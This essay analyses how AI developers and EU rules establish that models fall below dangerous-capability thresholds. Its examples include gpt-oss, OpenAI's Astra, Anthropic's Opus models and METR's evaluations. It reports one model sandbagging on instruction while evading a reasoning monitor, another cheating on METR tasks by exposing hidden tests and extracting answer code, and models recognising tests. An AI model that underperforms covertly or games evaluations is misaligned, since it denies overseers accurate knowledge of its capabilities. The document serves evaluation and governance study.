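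Under the Code, o3 would probably not have been a valid reference for gpt-oss. It was on the market before July 2025, OpenAI knew it well, and a one-point difference might count as negligible. But OpenAI could monitor people using o3 and cut off their access, whereas anyone can run gpt-oss unobserved. The Code lists keeping the parameters private, at least initially, among its examples of safety mitigations, so publishing them is a known difference that could increase the risk. OpenAI's comparison avoids this problem because it concerns a capability threshold, and a model's capabilities are the same whether or not its use is monitored.

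Similarity to an assessed model can also be evidence that a model is above a threshold. In its sample policy, METR presumes that a model is above the threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it matches Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on biology benchmarks. The developers of those three models had all concluded, as a precaution, that their models might have reached an equivalent threshold. Better evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, can overturn the presumption. Using similarity this way is easier to defend than using it to show that a model is below a threshold, because a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards instead of missing ones.

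### A smaller model released with a larger one

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b at the same time. Wallace and colleagues concentrated on gpt-oss-120b because it is more capable, and OpenAI's findings about worst-case fine-tuning concern that model. Anyone who uses those findings to conclude that gpt-oss-20b is below High is relying on the larger model as a reference.

The model card contains general benchmark scores for both, which make it possible to check the ranking. These are for the highest reasoning setting.

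| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, with tools) | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, with tools) | 80.9 | 74.2 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult medical conversations) | 30.0 | 10.8 |

The smaller model has about a sixth of the parameters and took just over a tenth of the computing time to train. It scores far lower on the medical conversations and clearly lower in science, which OpenAI attributes to its smaller size. But in software engineering it is within two points of the larger model, and it scores slightly higher at the medium reasoning setting. It also scores higher on the mathematics test, although both models are so close to the maximum that the difference means little.

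gpt-oss-20b looks much weaker than the larger model on science and medicine but almost equal to it on software, so a developer's conclusion would depend on which skills it compared. If skill at cyberattacks resembles software engineering, the smaller model's size adds very little safety margin, and its classification depends on how far the larger model is from the threshold. That distance seemed large for cybersecurity in 2025, so the classification was probably right. In biology the larger model was closer to the threshold, but the smaller one's weakness in science provides some extra margin.

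The scores also show why the Code needs its margin of error, since two equally capable models will each come out ahead on some benchmarks by chance. If a new model were exactly as good as its reference, it would have only about a one in a thousand chance of never coming out ahead on ten independent benchmarks. The margin should be large enough to allow for this random variation, and the developer should set it before seeing the scores.

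### When a lower score does not mean a lower risk

Some evidence suggests that general scores are a reasonable guide to dangerous knowledge among related models. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but not in the training of o4-mini, another of its models with similar general scores. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two did about equally well. A difference between models that looks important may therefore not matter, though this evidence comes from one pair of models from one company.

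A comparison with an assessed model can mislead for several reasons, the simplest being that a model may refuse to answer. On a set of long questions about making biological weapons, gpt-oss as released scored about zero because it declined to answer. After training that removed its refusals and improved its biology skills, it scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. The developer should therefore compare versions of Wren and Heron that don't refuse.

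Tools and extra training can also reverse the ranking, but their effect depends on the subject. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. Neither helped with cyberattacks. The model had never refused those tasks, and 74% of the time it didn't try to use the browser, even after being trained with it. A developer that gives Wren a browser should therefore worry more about the comparison in biology than in cybersecurity, at least with models like these.

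Cost is easier to overlook. A smaller model is usually cheaper to run, so an attacker can make more attempts for the same money. Suppose Heron completes a certain attack 2% of the time at $10 an attempt, and Wren 1% of the time at $2. An attacker who has $200, and can tell when an attempt has worked, gets 20 attempts with Heron or 100 with Wren:

Heron: 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Wren: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

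Wren has half Heron's success rate but gives this attacker nearly twice the chance of success. The Code's benchmark condition would not detect this, but its last condition, which covers other grounds for thinking the risk is higher, should. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use and ease of fine-tuning among the factors their comparison left out.

Chemical regulators have long dealt with a similar inference, called *read-across*, in which a company predicts the toxicity of an untested substance from tests on a similar one. Structural similarity alone can mislead. Benzene and toluene differ by one small group of atoms, but benzene causes leukaemia and toluene is not known to, largely because the body breaks them down differently. The European Chemicals Agency therefore expects an explanation of why the similarity should extend to the particular effect, and has often rejected predictions that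 lacked a good one. The equivalent for Wren would be a reason to think that whatever lowers its general scores also limits what it can do for an attacker. The trends for small models suggest that its size is a more plausible reason in biology than in finding software flaws.

### Small increases along a chain of models

The Code lets a developer disregard minor increases in capability. One such increase may be harmless, but a developer releases many models. If each could serve as the reference for the next, and each could be better than the last by up to δ points, the n-th model could score as much as

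s₀ + n · δ

where s₀ is the score of the only model that anyone had fully assessed. With Heron at 48 on the laboratory test and δ at 2, the fourth model in the chain could score 56, above the dangerous level of 55, although no single step looked important. If every model has to be compared with Heron directly, none can score above 50.

The Code mostly prevents such a chain. Apart from the older models, a reference must have gone through the full risk assessment. A model that qualified by comparison has skipped parts of it, and the Code requires developers to complete these "exempted and/or reduced parts" if the reference loses its status. On this reading, Wren can never be a reference for another model. To use a stronger reference than Heron, the developer must assess a stronger model in full and establish that its risks are acceptable in themselves, not just similar to Heron's.

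A single model may still drift from the version that was assessed. Under the Code, developers do not have to repeat parts of a model's earlier assessment that are still appropriate. A developer that releases a series of small updates as versions of one model might keep relying on old results, even though it must reassess the model when its capabilities change materially.

American regulation of medical devices shows what can happen without such a rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without new clinical trials. The earlier device may have been cleared the same way, and the first in the chain may date from before 1976, when Congress gave the FDA broad powers over devices. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled a metal-on-metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared this way, after an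 unusually high share of patients needed a second operation. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the process was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it. The committee did not claim that devices cleared this way were generally unsafe.

The Code's exception for models released before July 2025 looks similar to the FDA's treatment of devices sold before 1976. It should do less damage, because AI models become outdated quickly and developers will soon have no use for these older ones as references. A hip implant from the 1970s, by contrast, could remain a relevant comparison for decades.

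### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one of three existing open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of the four, with a clear lead on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models, so these gaps probably overstate how much gpt-oss added.

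Commitment 6 of the Code requires developers to protect their models' parameters from theft, but exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief who could download a stronger model for free has little reason to steal Wren. The exemption covers only security, so the developer still has to assess Wren's risks and, where necessary, reduce them. Unlike Appendix 2, Commitment 6 specifies no benchmarks or safety margin, and it is unclear whether a model that is weaker overall but better at cyberattacks would qualify.

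A US export rule issued in January 2025 used similar reasoning. It would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not of closed models less powerful than the best open one. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before companies were due to comply with most of it.

That a model is no more capable than what is already available is a different claim from the claim that it is below a threshold, and either can be true without the other. Take the laboratory test again, with its dangerous level of 55:

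| Best open model | New model | No more capable than what is available? | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | Yes | No |
| 30 | 40 | No | Yes |

In the first case, the new model could help a novice do serious harm, and the developer argues only that the novice could already get that help elsewhere. This argument is relevant to deciding whether to release the model, because withholding it may prevent little harm. But the new model can still add to the harm if it is cheaper, easier to use or better known than the open model. The argument also does not justify reporting that the new model lacks the capability.

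If developers rely only on this argument, the most permissive company sets the standard for everyone. Each new open model raises the baseline for later comparisons, so releases that each add 3 points to the best open score can all look insignificant, though ten of them add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers of open models also consider absolute risk, so that a series of small steps doesn't carry open models to the High or Critical level unnoticed. They thought even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Once an open model does, the developer of any weaker model can claim the Code's exemption from security duties, even if that model is also above the High level.

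## How developers have ruled dangerous capabilities out

OpenAI applied its own policy when it decided that gpt-oss was below the High level in biology. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set their own capability thresholds, test their own models and decide whether a model has crossed one. The policies differ most in what the company must do when the tests are inconclusive.

### Who decides, and what happens in doubt

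In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determined its safeguards. A model could keep the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stricter ones. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

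Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release "models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Models that reach the Critical threshold also need safeguards during development. Read literally, "reach" means that a model counts as below a threshold until someone shows otherwise, but OpenAI has often treated models as High without such proof. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership decides.

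Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests. The company sets an "alert threshold" that a model should cross before it reaches the dangerous capability level. If a model crosses the threshold, it gets a closer assessment, and internal governance bodies review the response. Otherwise, it counts as below the capability level until the next round of tests. This is safe only if the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous capability level is larger than the error in the tests.

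Suppose a model called Wren scores 41 on the laboratory test, where 55 counts as dangerous, and its evaluators think a skilled attacker could raise that score by up to 20 points. Anthropic's 2025 rule would require stricter safeguards, because Wren could plausibly reach 61. A rule with an alert threshold of 50 would not require them, because Wren's measured score is below 50.

Anthropic has since changed its approach. The later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses capability thresholds in recommendations for the whole industry, and the company now assesses its own models in periodic Risk Reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI is also rewriting its rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).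 A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, but it can also revise one that its models are about to cross. Anyone relying on a claim that a model falls below a threshold therefore needs to know which version of the threshold the claim refers to.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards are required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so.

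Part of the evidence came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. The groups were small, and someone with a good plan is still far from having a weapon. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI models in practical work. But Anthropic did not need strong evidence to apply stricter safeguards, because its rule required them in case of doubt. American and British government institutes also tested Opus 4 before release.

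Anthropic concluded at the same time that Opus 4 was below the next threshold, which would have required ASL-4. The limits of the testing matter more for this claim, because a small trial or weak elicitation is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

Anthropic's policy did not require new tests of dangerous capabilities before the release of Claude Opus 4.1 in August. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the policy required them only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one, meaning it had at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway to track the model's progress.

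### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) details the evidence for a precautionary rating. OpenAI gave Astra four written tests of the practical knowledge a novice would need in a laboratory. Each had an *indicative threshold*, a score that suggests the model may have reached the High level. On three tests, the threshold was about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the fourth, which tested tacit knowledge, it was the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

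| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI used the last column and concluded that Astra had exceeded three of the four thresholds. Counting refusals as successes determined the result on the tacit-knowledge test. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, left refused questions out of its calculation. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

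Written tests are weak evidence that a model can help a novice in the laboratory, and OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be too easy to show differences between current models. It acknowledges that laboratory studies might eventually overturn the rating. If the rating is too high, the main drawback is that the model will refuse some researchers' legitimate questions.

### How Astra reached the Critical level

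To meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, a model has to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" by itself, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

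The first automated results were hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but it may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

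OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack widely used software. They supervised but gave it no ideas or advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

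Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, while its definition requires "many" systems. It could have used this gap as a reason to ask for more examples before designating the model as having reached the threshold. Since Astra had already broken into an up-to-date browser by itself, the extra evidence would probably have changed little, and OpenAI would have spent longer developing the model without the safeguards it needed.

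### What OpenAI ruled out for Astra

OpenAI was less cautious about the thresholds it thought Astra had not reached. In biology, a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without people. Astra took four tests that required predicting the results of biological experiments, such as how a small change to a protein affects its function. Astra did not reach the indicative threshold on any of them, and OpenAI took this as enough to conclude that it did not have to treat the model as Critical.

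The score closest to its threshold was 0.528, against 0.600, on a test about engineering the shells of viruses used to deliver genes. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 on the same test. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds for the three newer tests were difficult to set. It chose them partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them as it learns more.

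A test that OpenAI was retiring shows that a low score can be misleading. Models had to identify working proteins in groups of five, each of which contained exactly one. Picking one at random should succeed about 20% of the time, but Astra scored 0% and the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Astra's result probably reflects its approach to the task more than its knowledge of biology. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of Astra had worked out from the name of a setting that only one protein in each group was correct.

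SecureBio's results are somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's own. The two versions of Astra it tested were the first models to design viable proteins within the time and computing limits of its test. The version without refusals also set a record on a test of evading biosecurity screening, scoring 0.728 against the previous best of 0.726. SecureBio's experts were unsure whether that version's best answer would work in practice. These results don't show that Astra is Critical, but designing proteins is closer to the ability in question than predicting experimental results is.

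OpenAI also concluded that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement. In one test, Astra had to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Its score of 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, was below the indicative threshold. With so few bugs, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points. OpenAI notes that another test, on speeding up the training of a small language model, shows little about whether Astra could run a training project at the scale of a frontier model.

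These negative findings also depend on Astra having tried to do well on the tests. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring missed almost every case for both models. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

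Astra did this only on instruction, and OpenAI found it better behaved than its predecessor in other tests. The result therefore isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged on the biology tests, but it does mean that the absence of suspicious reasoning isn't strong evidence that Astra was doing its best. Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations would be a better check, since it restored the full performance of the sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues studied.

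### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

Anthropic's case that Opus 5.5 falls below the CB-2 threshold relies heavily on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be below CB-2 because of certain weaknesses. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and had not improved on several of these weaknesses, which limit how well the model can replace scarce human experts.

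This is more informative than comparing average scores, because Anthropic identifies what the model lacks and why an attacker would need it. But the finding is only as reliable as the one for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also claims only that the model did not improve on "several" of the weaknesses, so it may have improved on others. And a weakness such as poor judgement about which approach to pursue might disappear if an expert supervised the model or another developer wrote better software around it.

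Anthropic had assessed Claude Opus 5 similarly in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model says Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of such reports, considers this kind of inference reasonable as long as the new model's lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. The same caveat applies to Opus 5.5, which costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). An attacker could therefore make about 1.7 times as many attempts for the same money.

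Anthropic found Opus 5.5 equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research, but still far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. It also reports measuring no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" of its development work. The words "sustained" and "AI-attributable" make the threshold harder to cross. A doubling in the pace of work that lasted only a month would not be sustained. If the doubling lasted a year but Anthropic had also hired many researchers, the company might not be able to attribute it to AI. Inconclusive evidence therefore leaves the model below the threshold, whereas the 2025 rule would have placed it above.

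Before release, METR (2026) separately assessed whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic reports that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion. But METR had access for only 10 business days, half the period the EU's Code gives as an example, and its capability testing used five tasks. METR describes the evaluation as preliminary and did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

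### What replaces a saturated test

Once models get nearly everything right on a test, the test is *saturated*, and it can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI retired two older cybersecurity tests for this reason before it assessed Astra. One replacement, a reverse-engineering benchmark with 262 programs, is already nearly saturated, as Astra solved 99.2% of it when allowed four attempts. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are fully saturated too and that the company is "going on vibes". Developers now rely more on other kinds of evidence, some of which they control more than others.

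| Evidence | What it can show | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | What a model can do against realistic targets | Outside experts can do it, but the developer controls access and time |
| Uplift study with volunteers | How much a model helps people | Outsiders can run one, preferably on a version without refusals |
| Staff survey | Whether the people who use a model think it could replace them | None, unless outsiders can question staff |
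| Internal productivity measures | Whether research is actually speeding up | None, unless outsiders can inspect the data |

Red-teaming is most convincing when it succeeds. Astra's attack on the browser demonstrated an ability that no benchmark score could have established. If Astra had failed, the experts would have had to work out whether 29 hours was too short. Uplift studies measure a model's effect on people more directly, but they are so slow that a new model may come out before the study of the old one is finished.

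Staff surveys are quick and use knowledge that outsiders lack. In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Even if the 16 were a random sample, up to about 17% of all staff could disagree, at 95% confidence. The 16 estimated that the model raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%. Employees may also own shares in the company and know which answer would delay a release.

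People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had in fact taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people have not necessarily become better at estimating the effect.

Measures of productivity avoid this problem if they record finished work instead of opinions. They have to cover the whole research process, because a large speed-up in one part of it may have a modest effect overall. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

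1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes the coding five times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times as fast, because the researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. A company whose programmers now code five times as fast can therefore report honestly that its research has not doubled in speed.

This method also detects a doubling only after it has happened. If the threshold requires a sustained change, the company may need several months of data to confirm it, and by then the model may have helped build its successor. Productivity measures are a useful check on earlier predictions, but developers still need tests that give some warning.

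### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026. It tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, for example, it submitted code that revealed the hidden tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted the source code containing the expected answer.

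METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A task of 11,400 hours would take a person working 2,000 hours a year nearly six years. The range is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks legitimately if it hadn't found a shortcut, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

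METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together, these led METR to believe that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

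The argument therefore rests mostly on category-level evidence. METR had tested the model itself, but the result was too uncertain to use, so METR inferred the model's level from its scores on other tests and the progress of earlier models. The inference also depends on the reasonable premise that the best existing models were well short of automating research. Full automation is such a demanding threshold that the model could be considerably better than METR thought and still not reach it. The same evidence would give much weaker support to a claim that the model was below the High level, which is closer to the model's estimated capability.

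The trend would also be a poor guide to a model that departed from it, which is the kind of model METR's own test was meant to detect. The scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, though METR had good access in other respects, including to a version without refusals and to the model's unedited reasoning.

METR acknowledges limits on its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

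### Whether the reports support the companies' claims

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies often reported that a model did well on biology or cybersecurity tests and then concluded, without explaining why, that it was not too dangerous. He also argued that they elicited their models' abilities poorly and published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

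The 2026 reports partly address the first complaint. For each biology test, OpenAI gives Astra's score, the score that would have concerned the company, and some account of where that threshold came from. Readers can disagree with a threshold of 0.600, for example, but they can see that Astra scored 0.072 below it. For its CB-2 finding, Anthropic gives a reason that other experts could dispute. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of the company's periodic reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it could have withheld.

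The second complaint still applies. OpenAI writes that it used scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" and that its results are a lower bound, since fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could reveal more capability. It doesn't set a safety margin for each biology threshold to account for this. If better elicitation added 0.1 to Astra's score of 0.528, Astra would be above the threshold. Evaluators could estimate the possible gain by reporting scores at several token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, and after fine-tuning on similar tasks.

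Models' awareness of being tested is another problem, and a longer report can't fix it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agrees with the company that this awareness had not yet distorted the results much, but expects later models to recognize tests better and mention it less.

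Once a developer accepts that a model is above a threshold, it has to show that its safeguards are good enough, and the standard of proof for that may be even less clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, describes the proposed safeguards against misuse as sensible but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

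## How long a below-threshold finding stays valid

OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the Critical level in biology after testing particular versions of the model with the tools and prompts of 2026. A finding like this can be correct at the time and wrong a year later. The developer or another company may train the model further, or people may find better ways to use it, through new tools, better prompts or more computation at run time. The threshold may also move, as the EU's does when the most advanced models improve.

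The table shows whether each change brings a model that is below a threshold closer to it.

| Change | Fixed compute threshold | Fixed capability threshold | EU test of high-impact capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trains the model further | Closer | Usually closer | Usually closer |
| Tools, prompts or run-time computation improve | No effect | Closer | Closer, unless rival models gain as much |
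| The most advanced models improve | No effect | No effect | Further away |

An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the top class as the frontier rises. In practice, this mostly helps providers of new models, because the European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Its guidelines provide for later reassessment only of models that the Commission designated, and describe no procedure for models that entered the category because of their compute and later fell behind.

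For a risk threshold, changes outside the model can also make it safer. The *Code of Practice* lists the balance between attackers and defenders among the sources of systemic risk. For example, a model's hacking skill does less harm once software companies have fixed the flaws the model could find.

### How much a finished model can improve

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of the gains available after a model's main training run. They converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, which they call the *compute-equivalent gain*:

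CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model with the improvement, and C′ is the compute a model without it would need to get the same score.

For example, one group of researchers improved a program that picks the best of a model's answers to mathematics problems. They trained it on human ratings of each step instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by about 8 points. On the same test, using 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the improvement had the same effect as using about 8 times as much training compute (200^(8/20)).

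The table gives some of their other estimates, each for the benchmarks on which the method helped.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
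| Software that divides a task among copies of the model | Over 10 | None | 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements studied raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Generating more answers could also help a lot. On a set of coding problems, a 300-million-parameter model given a million attempts did better than a 9-billion-parameter model given a thousand, although the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

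Such gains would barely show in a developer's compute records. Suppose someone fine-tunes Wren using 1% of its original compute, and on some tasks this improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Wren's total rises from 8.4 × 10^24 to about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold, but on those tasks it now performs like a model trained with 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

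The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used had a reason to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. The largest figures are hard to believe. For one mathematics model, the formula gives a gain of 1.2 million, and the main reason is probably that the formula doesn't describe how scores on that test rise with compute. Many gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several improvements gives less than the product of their separate gains.

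Developers now build some of these methods into their models, so a good evaluation already includes them. More recent results from McFadyen and colleagues on token budgets and from *AI4AI at Test-Time* on scaffolding suggest that models still have room to improve, though how much varies by subject. Anyone with access to a model could apply methods like these after its developer finishes testing.

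### When EU law reopens a finding

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so releasing an update under a new name doesn't reset the compute count. Wren's developer can use another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP before it reaches the EU threshold. If it uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP on updates each quarter, it will cross the threshold in the sixth quarter, and it must notify the Commission once it can foresee crossing it.

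A provider that has persuaded the Commission to take its model out of the category must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it becomes known that they will. It must also do so if the decision turns out to have relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, and the guidelines make no exception for honest mistakes. The Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model later even if nothing was wrong with the original information.

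The guidelines are less clear about cases where the model stays the same and only outside circumstances change. Suppose the Commission accepted that a model was well behind the frontier because of its benchmark scores, and outside researchers then published scaffolding that raised those scores by 20 points. The guidelines don't specify whether this is a change in the facts or a sign that the original scores were incomplete. A cautious provider would notify the Commission in either case. If the model had always been below the compute threshold, there would be no decision to reopen, and better scaffolding would not trigger a notification.

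### When another company modifies the model

Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

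If the original model has systemic risk and the modification passes this test, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The company that modified it must then notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

The Commission chose a relative figure because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That is reasonable for a model with systemic risk, because its provider has to assess those risks anyway, but Wren's developer has no such duty while Wren is below the threshold.

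Typical fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, and expects more to do so as companies spend more on modifying models. Until then, the test will miss most of the low-compute improvements that Davidson and colleagues describe.

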